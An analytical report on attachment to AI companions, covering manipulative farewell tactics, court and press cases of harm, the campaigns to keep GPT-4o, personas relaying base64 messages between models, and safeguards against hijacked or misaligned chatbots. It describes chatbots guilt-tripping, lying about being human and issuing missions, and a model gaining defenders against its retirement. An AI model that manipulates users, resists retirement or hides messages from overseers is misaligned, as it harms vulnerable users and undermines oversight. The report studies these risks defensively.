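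To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" passes unless the person chose "none". Opus 4.5 also belongs to the same family as the chatbots it was judging, so it may miss some of the same problems they do.

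The researchers could check the ratings of actualised disempowerment against only a handful of confirmed examples. They argue that an imprecise classifier would have flagged far more conversations than theirs did. That is reasonable, but when real cases are this rare, even a few false positives can outnumber them.

### How common attachment and harm were

The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

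| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
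| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe attachment appeared in about 0.08% of Claude conversations. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The two companies' figures are similar in size, although they count different things. Claude is a general-purpose assistant, so the rate on a companion app is probably much higher.

Signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, more than half of those 270 would be mistakes. But Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because many people who act on a chatbot's advice never come back to tell it what happened.

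In the typical case of actualised action distortion, the user sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted sending it. Some wrote that the message had not sounded like them. In cases of distorted beliefs, users adopted conspiracy theories or decided that someone was secretly in love with them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of these users expressed no regret, because they still held these beliefs.

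The group summaries also describe the strongest cases of attachment, in which users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some kept documents of the relationship's history and added them to each new conversation. Others set up "verification handshakes", apparently to confirm that the same companion had returned. A hijacker who could read the old chats would know the correct response to the handshake. The documents would also give the hijacker another place to plant false memories.

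### Attachment and the signs of actual harm

Among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, Sharma and colleagues compared how often signs of actualised disempowerment appeared at each level of the four amplifying factors. The signs appeared more often the more attached the user was. Attachment and authority projection were more strongly associated with the signs than reliance and vulnerability were.

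This is what one would expect if a bond made people easier to steer. No other evidence of this kind comes from so many real conversations. But the data cannot rule out at least three other explanations.

People in a crisis may be both more attached to a chatbot and more easily misled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of 10,000 risky conversations involve someone in a crisis. Of the people in a crisis, 20% are attached to the chatbot, compared with 2.5% of the others. Whether or not they are attached, 10% of those in a crisis do something they regret, compared with 1% of the others. Then 7% of attached users do something they regret, compared with 2.5% of unattached users, even though attachment has no effect. The published comparison examines each of the four factors separately, so it does not separate the effect of attachment from that of vulnerability.

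Attached users may also be more likely to report what they did. Someone who uses Claude to write one awkward text message will probably send it and close the window, while someone who regards Claude as a partner may come back an hour later to describe the reply and say they cried. Even if both people regretted sending the message, the model could detect regret only in the second conversation.

The measures of attachment and harm also overlap, so the same belief could count as evidence of both. One group of severely attached users believed that they had awakened a conscious being in Claude and had a special duty to protect it. Beliefs about AI consciousness are also among the examples of actualised reality distortion.

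The result for authority projection is based on particularly few cases. Only 539 conversations in the sample reached the moderate or severe level, and some of those were misclassified because the user had told Claude to call *them* "Master". The severe level was also more common than the moderate one, which is odd for a severity scale and suggests that the model did not apply it reliably.

Even if attachment caused some of the harm, most of the harm would probably fall on users who showed little or no attachment. About 4,150 conversations, or 0.28%, showed moderate or severe attachment. If those conversations were ten times as likely as the rest to end in actualised disempowerment, they would account for less than 3% of cases. If they were a hundred times as likely, they would account for about 22%.

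### Users who asked to be told what to do

The logs also differ from an attack in that, according to Anthropic, Claude did not usually push people towards anything. They asked what to do or write, Claude told them, and they seldom objected. In some groups of conversations, Claude supplied dozens of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

People need little obedience to follow advice they asked for, but someone who hijacked a chatbot could exploit the habit. If the man in the opening example asked for help with a message to his brother, a compromised chatbot could write one that made their quarrel permanent. This would work if he habitually sent its drafts without reading them, whether or not he was fond of it.

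Some heavy users would have few people to show the draft to. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the other users had some support and used Claude to fill the gaps.

User ratings are an unreliable way to detect this sort of problem. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which matters if developers train models on user approval. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had acted on false beliefs. A hijacker who used a chatbot to mislead people might therefore still get good ratings, while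 one who talked them into things they soon regretted would be more likely to draw complaints.

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample over that year, especially from June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

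Claude's users mostly asked for the influence they got, but chatbots on companion apps often try to influence users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports an audit of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

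On PolyBuzz and Talkie, more than half of the replies to goodbyes were manipulative. The rate was 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves Flourish out, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. The study's abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as real, but no human user sent any of them.

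The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also claimed they would suffer, demanded an answer to a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These tactics appeared after four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

The audit fits the idea that commercial pressure leads to manipulation, since the five apps that manipulated users all sold extras and Flourish did not. But six apps are too few to establish the cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and someone may have written a character to be possessive because users enjoy that. The researchers leave open whether such replies come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or something nobody planned.

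In real conversations, only 11.5% of Flourish users and 23% of users of Cleverbot, an older chatbot, said goodbye. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones, so a tactic triggered by goodbyes would mostly reach the people who talk the most.

### Curiosity, anger and guilt

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table compares the averages from the two experiments.

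| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Likelihood of quitting the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

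The often-quoted 14-fold increase compares the number of messages in the first two rows, though the published averages imply nearly 16-fold. The ratio is large because hardly anyone replied to a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent three or four short messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived, and the researchers tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra messages. Curiosity accounted for them when the chatbot had one more thing to say. Anger accounted for them with all five manipulative replies, though it did not make people stay longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick rebuke and left. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of the effect. The researchers did not randomly assign these feelings, so the evidence that the feelings caused the extra messages is weaker than the evidence that the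 manipulative replies did.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. When the chatbot role-played grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

### What follows if the tactic needs no bond

These participants had talked with the chatbot for 15 minutes. A further experiment with 1,160 people compared 5 and 15 minutes of conversation before the goodbye, and the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both. An attacker who only wants someone's attention for another minute can therefore get it even if the person feels no attachment to the chatbot.

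The experiments leave open whether an emotional bond makes these tactics more effective. Ten extra minutes of small talk do not create a bond, and the researchers varied the length of the conversation only for the reply that relies on curiosity, which even a stranger can provoke. The researchers point out that guilt usually depends on an existing relationship, so begging, the weakest tactic in the table, could be the one that attachment strengthens most.

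The table also suggests how an attacker might avoid attention. Begging and grabbing made people want to quit the app, while the appeal to curiosity kept them longest without making them want to quit. A patient hijacker would have good reason to avoid emotional scenes, at least with users not already used to them.

### Sixteen people in love with a chatbot

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. All but one were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps and others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek.

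The companions often asked for care. One woman told hers every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. She came to think that he could feel alive only while they were talking, and so might need the relationship more than she did. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

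One woman's chatbot companion would act angry and block her, and she had to send many messages to win it back. The arguments used up her daily allowance of free messages, after which she had to pay for more. Her case comes closer than the audit to showing how an app can turn attachment into income, although she could not know whether anyone had designed the quarrels for that purpose.

In the study's harshest case of pressure, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had begun criticising her clothes, and it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened but still ended the relationship, and she has been afraid to start another. A different user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come more from the role than from any commercial aim.

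Other users made small concessions. One woman's companion acted jealous of her human boyfriend, so she started calling him her best friend when she talked to it. She kept seeing him, and the companion sent notifications asking why she was with somebody else. Another user deleted her companion's app as planned, though its farewell made her doubt the decision.

These stories show that people can feel real pressure from a companion and still refuse its requests. The study cannot establish how often this happens, because it had only 16 participants, and the researchers approached some of them after seeing their online posts about their relationships. People who had given up money or a job for a chatbot might have been less willing to talk. The title and much of the discussion also present the companions as designed to hold on to their users, but users' accounts cannot establish what the companies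 intended. Chen and Hiniker also worked on the earlier collection of deceptive patterns, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Following one person over time

Nobody in these studies is known to have talked to a hijacked or scheming chatbot, so the logs can't be used to measure how well such attacks work. The harm they record came from chatbots' sycophancy. A successful attack might also be hard to spot in such data. If a compromised companion persuaded a user to copy a file and the user never mentioned it again, the conversation would look like ordinary advice.

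Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether a person became more obedient as the bond grew. With users' consent, a company could test this without an attacker by picking a harmless suggestion its chatbot often makes, such as booking an overdue dental appointment, and checking whether the same people follow it more often after they become attached than before. This comparison would control for lasting differences in personality, but not for the effect of a crisis that began in the meantime. The company would also have to link months of each person's most private conversations, creating a record that would be useful to a hijacker.

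To follow relationships as they develop, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and building simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). The November announcement describes plans but no results. It mentions, only as a possibility, that stronger attachment could make people more open to harmful suggestions.

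Simulated users are better suited to testing chatbots than to measuring how people respond. Court documents can cover months of a real person's conversations and what that person did afterwards. But cases reach court because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how many equally attached people received similar messages and ignored them.

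## Cases of attached users acting on a chatbot's influence

Courts and reporters have documented a few people whose actions under a chatbot's influence went far beyond prolonging a conversation. In each case, it matters how strong the bond was, what the chatbot wrote, what the person did, what else could explain those actions, and whether anyone had compromised the model. Nobody can find out what these people would have done without the chatbot, but dates sometimes show whether the bond or the plan came first.

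### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences and was sentenced to nine years, which he began in a secure psychiatric hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes Chail's messages to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

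Chail's bond with the chatbot, Sarai, was only three weeks old but intense. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, and he expected to join Sarai after his death. He had also heard a female voice since childhood and believed that it and the chatbot were the same being, so his bond with the chatbot may have continued a relationship that already existed in his mind.

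Some of Sarai's replies discouraged Chail and others encouraged him. When he wrote that he would probably die carrying out his purpose, it answered that his purpose was to live. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and it told him this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

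Chail's plan to kill the Queen predated his attachment to the chatbot. Hilliard found that he had thought of killing her earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get near her. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

Three psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic at the time, and Hilliard accepted that he was. Professor Blackwood, the one psychiatrist who thought he was not, still said that the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, thought loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai was quite a big part of his motivation.

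Chail also credited Sarai with stopping him. Two months later, he told police that he gave himself up because he remembered it had told him his purpose was to live, and Hilliard included this in his findings. By then Chail had reason to describe his surrender favourably. If the account is true, his attachment made him take what the chatbot said more seriously, whether it encouraged him or held him back.

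The judge's remarks give no indication that anyone had tampered with Replika. The aim was Chail's own, and Sarai mostly went along with him, as a sycophantic chatbot would. The case is some evidence that attachment to a chatbot can strengthen an intention someone already has, but it does not show a chatbot giving someone a new one.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, set off to meet a woman in New York who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. He fell on the way to the train and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), draws on the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

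The transcript is only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", probably a typing error, and the chatbot began to flirt. It soon said its feelings for him were more than sisterly. He suggested meeting before they went any further, and it proposed a visit. He asked several times whether it was real. It insisted that it was, and gave him a street address and a door code.

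Wongbandue's family tried to keep him at home. His wife argued with him and hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of leaving, and his son called the police. Resisting such efforts evidently doesn't require a long-standing bond. Jean Booth, the romance-scam victim, ignored her friends after months of daily contact, but Wongbandue resisted his whole family after a conversation that takes five minutes to read.

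His cognitive problems and his apparent belief that a woman was expecting him probably mattered more. He had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. A notice that AI generated the messages had scrolled off the screen, and a small "AI" under the persona's name sat near a blue tick like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. If he did think it was a person, he was in that respect more like the victim of a romance scam than someone attached to a machine.

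The chatbot appears to have acted within Meta's internal rules. Those rules, which Reuters obtained, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or suggesting meetings. Four months after the death, the same persona invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real rooftop bar.

Nobody stood to gain from sending Wongbandue to the address. His wife had feared that somebody was luring him to the city to rob him, and a thief who controlled the chatbot would only have needed to give him a different address.

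### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

A lawsuit against Google describes behavior closer to obedience, though it is only one side's account. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued in March 2026. The suit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026).

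A man whose family sued Google over his suicide had begun using Gemini on 12 August 2025 for shopping and travel plans and had shown no sign of mental illness, according to Fine Day Radio's *Florida family sues Google*. After he upgraded to a more capable version, it allegedly called him "my king" and referred to itself as his wife. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini allegedly convinced him that it was conscious, that he had to free it from captivity, and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

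The complaint says that in late September he drove to a place near the airport and gave up when a truck he was expecting did not arrive. He died by suicide on 2 October, and his family holds the chatbot responsible.

If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot proposed an extreme act, and an attached user set out to do it within about seven weeks of first using the chatbot. The chatbot had also turned him against a relative who might have objected. But the messages that made him attached also gave him false beliefs about the world, so, as in Booth's case, those beliefs alone might explain what he did. An illness that began that summer could also have caused both his attachment and his obedience.

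According to CBS News, the family argues in its complaint that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction" but the expected result of Google's design. They have a legal reason to argue this, because it fits a product liability claim. The family does not allege that anyone hijacked Gemini.

A model keeping up a dramatic role-play could have produced the messages asking the man to free it, and the missions it gave him resembled science fiction. The messages also sound like a misaligned model with a plan, but a model that was really trying to escape would gain nothing from sending its only helper to wait for a truck that never came.

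A court could examine the full chat history at trial, but many such cases may never get that far. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has already settled litigation against it.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Far more people have acted on a chatbot's behalf by campaigning to keep it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

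*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Posts that said OpenAI had forced the change on users were much more likely than others to demand rights (52% against about 15%), but no more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts used such strong language, so the 52% figure is uncertain. Still, anger at losing a choice seems to have driven part of the protest, and people can feel that anger about a product they merely find useful.

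*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement, though a post could count towards two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the campaigners wanted to save, to sort the posts. The percentages are provisional because only one person has so far checked the reasons it assigned, using a sample of 200.

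The campaigners were defending GPT-4o even though OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement over it, partly because GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

Many users also objected to changes while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. An attached user may see a safeguard like this as damage to the companion. About a fifth of the posts with a specific demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes this switching, safety mechanisms and other adjustments.

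### Grief when a companion changes

Similar reactions followed changes to companion apps. Lai summarises a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of the closure of the app Soulmate. Users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others believed it could exist only on Soulmate and mourned it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt their companion had died, according to another study Lai reviews.

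A change in a chatbot's personality can cause grief even if the service continues. After OpenAI released GPT-5, a student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning.

These reactions also complicate the idea that bonds pass easily from one chatbot to another, which the study by Hwang and colleagues seemed to support. Users may accept a new model if they think of their companion as a character they can rebuild from saved text, but those who think of it as a particular model may refuse to switch, even if the developer says the old one is unsafe.

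### What a misaligned model would gain from defenders

A misaligned model could benefit from users who fight to keep it running. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for about six months after the first protest. With the same extra time, a misaligned model could talk to millions more people and continue whatever it was doing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Knox and colleagues had anticipated this problem, which they called the "empathic shutdown problem".

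A small number of defenders may be enough to get a company to reverse a decision. Wu counted 6,270 accounts, about one for every 128,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Many others may have complained to OpenAI directly or cancelled subscriptions, so the hashtag alone cannot explain the reversal. Defenders also failed to stop the February retirement, even though posting reached its highest level around that time.

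The campaigns do not show that GPT-4o tried to get users to defend it. People protest on behalf of things that cannot want anything, and Lai compares #keep4o to earlier revolts over changes to Twitter and Reddit. GPT-4o's original training could not have included news of its retirement, so it could have learned of it only from later updates, its users, its instructions or a web search. Even a written plea not to be retired would be weak evidence, because chatbots write what people ask for, as when OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the GPT-5 launch.

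OpenAI could look for better evidence in its logs. If GPT-4o had been recruiting defenders, it might have brought up its retirement unprompted, more often with attached users than with others, and suggested petitions or posts that users had not mentioned.

A model could also gain defenders without trying to. If a developer keeps popular models in service longer and trains their successors on ratings from the same users, it will tend to preserve whatever made those users protective. Successive models could then become increasingly hard to retire.

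### Users who spread chatbot personas

Some users have helped to spread a chatbot's persona. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes characters she calls "Spiral Personas", which talk mystically about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. She published it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She avoided using AI for the search in case a model sabotaged it. She guesses there are between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in total.

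In a typical case, a ChatGPT user announces in the spring of 2025 that an AI has "awakened". The user stops posting about old interests, and soon the chatbot appears to be writing most of the posts. The user and chatbot then begin a project, such as publishing "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that let a particular persona continue on another model. Some users write manifestos, hoping developers will train future models on them, and others campaign for AI rights.

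Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. She also found two personas conversing through their users in base64, a simple code that represents text as letters and digits. The messages she decoded included commitments to preserve life and avoid violence. The users presumably did not know what they were passing on, though they could have decoded it with a free tool. If so, they were relaying messages between machines on trust, a small favour that a hostile persona could also use.

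Lopez was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to make people more likely to become involved. She thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism did. But she had no comparison group, and people who post about awakened AI on public forums are likely to be interested in mysticism anyway.

Readers raised other objections in the comments:

- One asked what the users themselves believed. If they think that a conscious being needs help, they may be acting from misguided altruism, and "parasite" would be the wrong word.
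- Another wanted complete chat histories, because a strange message means less if the user spent days asking for it.
- Several thought that the chatbots were mirroring ideas that came from the users.
- Another found no support for the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic. The post now says only that most seem so to Lopez.

She replied that a persona can be parasitic even if its user helps willingly, and that she uses the word only where there is harm. But much of that harm consists of false beliefs, which she judged from public posts. She also says there is room to doubt whether the personas are "trying" to do anything, and thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without malice.

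*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to her post, asks what the comparison with parasites actually predicts. A simple calculation suggests one test. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who posts a seed reaches 1,000 readers, 1% of them try it, it works half the time, and one in ten of the people for whom it works posts a seed too. Each poster then produces

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

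new posters, and the chain dies out. If one in four posted a seed, the result would be 1.25 and the persona would spread, even if it had no intention of spreading.

Lopez saw the phenomenon subside in August 2025 and thinks OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was the likely reason. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o itself, rather than seeds, was producing most of the personas. Seeds also worked on GPT-5, so if they were the main cause, the personas should have kept spreading after the removal. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o returned within days and Lopez did not count new cases systematically.

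Some people who were attached and deeply involved recovered without any change to the model, most often because the persona told a lie too blatant to believe. Lopez's method cannot show how many others explained such lies away.

### How a hijacking would look from outside

None of the people in these cases is known to have talked to a hijacked companion, but a hijacking could easily have looked the same to their families. Wongbandue's relatives found an invitation and an address on his phone, and they would have found much the same thing if a thief had written the chatbot's instructions. The evidence that the chatbot was behaving normally comes from the company's rules and the reporter's later conversation with the same persona.

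Users rarely have evidence that a chatbot's instructions were altered, because the changes would appear in the operator's records, which outsiders normally cannot see. A careful attacker would restore the original instructions afterwards, and a victim who felt ashamed might delete the chat. A state or criminal group that ran its own companion app would also control the records.

Even a lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that no attacks had happened. If attackers had carried out ten small operations, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, as might be true of attacks on millions of users at once, that chance would be about 0.1%. A lack of confirmed cases would be much better evidence against large, crude attacks than against an attempt to steer a few chosen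 people.

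## Safeguards and rules, and the evidence for them

An attack on a few chosen people might never become public, so developers cannot wait for a confirmed case before deciding on safeguards. Safeguards can reduce four factors in the rough estimate at the start of this report: the number of attached users, the chance that a model tries to manipulate them, the share who fail to notice, and the extra compliance that a bond produces. If safeguards independently cut each of these factors by 30%, the number of people who comply because of a bond would fall by 76% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Other safeguards limit the harm after somebody has complied.

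Most existing safeguards address other problems, such as teenage suicide, bank fraud and stolen passwords. No known study has tested a safeguard on people attached to a chatbot that had started acting against their interests.

### Weaker bonds

A developer can train a chatbot to seek less of a relationship, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in October 2025. For instance, if a user wrote that they preferred ChatGPT to real people, it was supposed to answer kindly but stress the value of human company. In the company's automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new version behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. This large change in the chatbot's responses doesn't show that any users became less attached.

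The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that such training could weaken bonds, because it measured people's feelings. Its results suggest that moving 23 people from a warm chatbot to a cold one would spare about one of them the pattern of rising distress and falling enjoyment, but all 23 would get a chatbot that people tend to find less engaging and less understanding. Warm chatbots did not improve mental health on average, so most people might lose little by switching. But an average can hide a few isolated users for whom the evening conversation matters a great deal.

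Weakening an existing bond can hurt users, as the grief over changes to Replika and the loss of GPT-4o showed, and it does more harm than keeping a bond from forming. A developer could avoid much of that harm by making new companions less relationship-seeking and changing old ones slowly, with notice.

A narrower option is to stop chatbots from claiming to be lonely, frightened or hurt. They could still be friendly, but users would have less reason to feel guilty about refusing a request. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of such claims separately from other kinds of warmth. Deleting stored memories would leave an attacker less to read, but it is a less promising way to weaken bonds, since memory mostly made no difference to them in that trial.

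None of these measures would hinder a scammer with a jailbroken model, because he writes his own persona. A hijacker could make a chatbot affectionate again, but its users would be less attached to it when he took over. The measures help most against a misaligned model, because fewer people would be willing to defend it or do it favours. They would not make a compromised chatbot less convincing to people who aren't attached to it, and in Yazan's experiment the plainest assistant was the most persuasive.

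### Breaks and reminders

Several laws require companion apps to remind people that they are talking to a machine. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is plausible, but he cited no trial to support it.

There are reasons to doubt that reminding users they are talking to AI works. Participants in the month-long trials knew this and became more attached anyway. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders could hurt isolated users, who may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and feel worse each time an app reminds them that they are not talking to a person. This, too, is an argument that no trial has tested.

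Research on other kinds of warning gives some reason for pessimism about warning chatbot users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. It also cites experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If refusing advice feels like accusing the adviser of bias, people might feel even worse about refusing a chatbot companion they have had for several years.

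Reminders should help most when someone believes the chatbot is a person, as Thongbue Wongbandue apparently did. Victims of romance scammers need such a reminder most, but scammers won't display one.

Timing also limits the effect of pop-ups. The usual legal interval is three hours of continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening would never reach it. A two-week break, as in Kraut and Yang's experiment, may do more than a pop-up, though most of their participants may not have been attached to a chatbot.

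### Fewer compromises

Preventing a hijacking doesn't require anyone to give up a bond. The most direct protection is to control who can change a chatbot's instructions:

1. One employee proposes a change and another has to approve it.
2. The company's system adds a digital signature to the approved text.
3. The chatbot's server refuses to load any instructions without a valid signature.
4. A permanent log records each version, so that investigators can later see what a user's companion had been told to do.

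After the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Two months later Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed one of its own updates. Reviews can stop a rogue employee or an intruder, but not a harmful change that the company approves.

Stored memories need similar protection, because text planted in a document can end up among them. An app can ask the user before it saves anything from a web page or file, and show where each memory came from. People who see such questions daily will probably approve them without reading, so a safer rule is to bar outside text from creating any memories about the user's family, money or work.

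There is good evidence that asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, helps prevent account theft. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of takeover by more than 99% among business accounts, and by more than 98% when the password had already leaked. This was not a randomised trial, and malicious software on a user's own device can sometimes get round the second check. Still, no other safeguard in this section has such a large measured effect, and it takes an attached user a few seconds.

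Developers need audits to detect a hidden aim in the model itself, which account security cannot address. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested such audits at Anthropic. They trained a model with a secret objective, which was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers in training, even when this made the answers worse. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

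The teams knew there was something to find, and the model was weak by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might hide its aim better, though auditors also have better tools now. Access probably matters more than the model's capability or the auditors' tools. Outside auditors of a companion app would have only as much access as the fourth team unless the company or the law let them see more.

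Users could also get a notice whenever a chatbot's persona, underlying model or owner changes. This would make it harder for whoever takes over a chatbot to inherit its users' trust. The notice should come from outside the chat, for example from the app store, because a hijacker could suppress a message inside it. Notices would work best for sales and major updates, because a hijacker would not report a takeover, and users who got a notice for every small revision would soon ignore them all.

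These measures do almost nothing to stop scammers who use jailbroken models, because they control their own accounts and instructions. A provider can close a scammer's account if it notices the abuse, but the scammer can switch to a model that runs on his own computer.

### Earlier detection

Filters that judge one message at a time missed romance-baiting, so a detector would have to read the whole conversation and look for a change in what the chatbot asks for. For example, a companion chatbot that has never mentioned money and then asks for a loan is suspicious, even if each message is polite.

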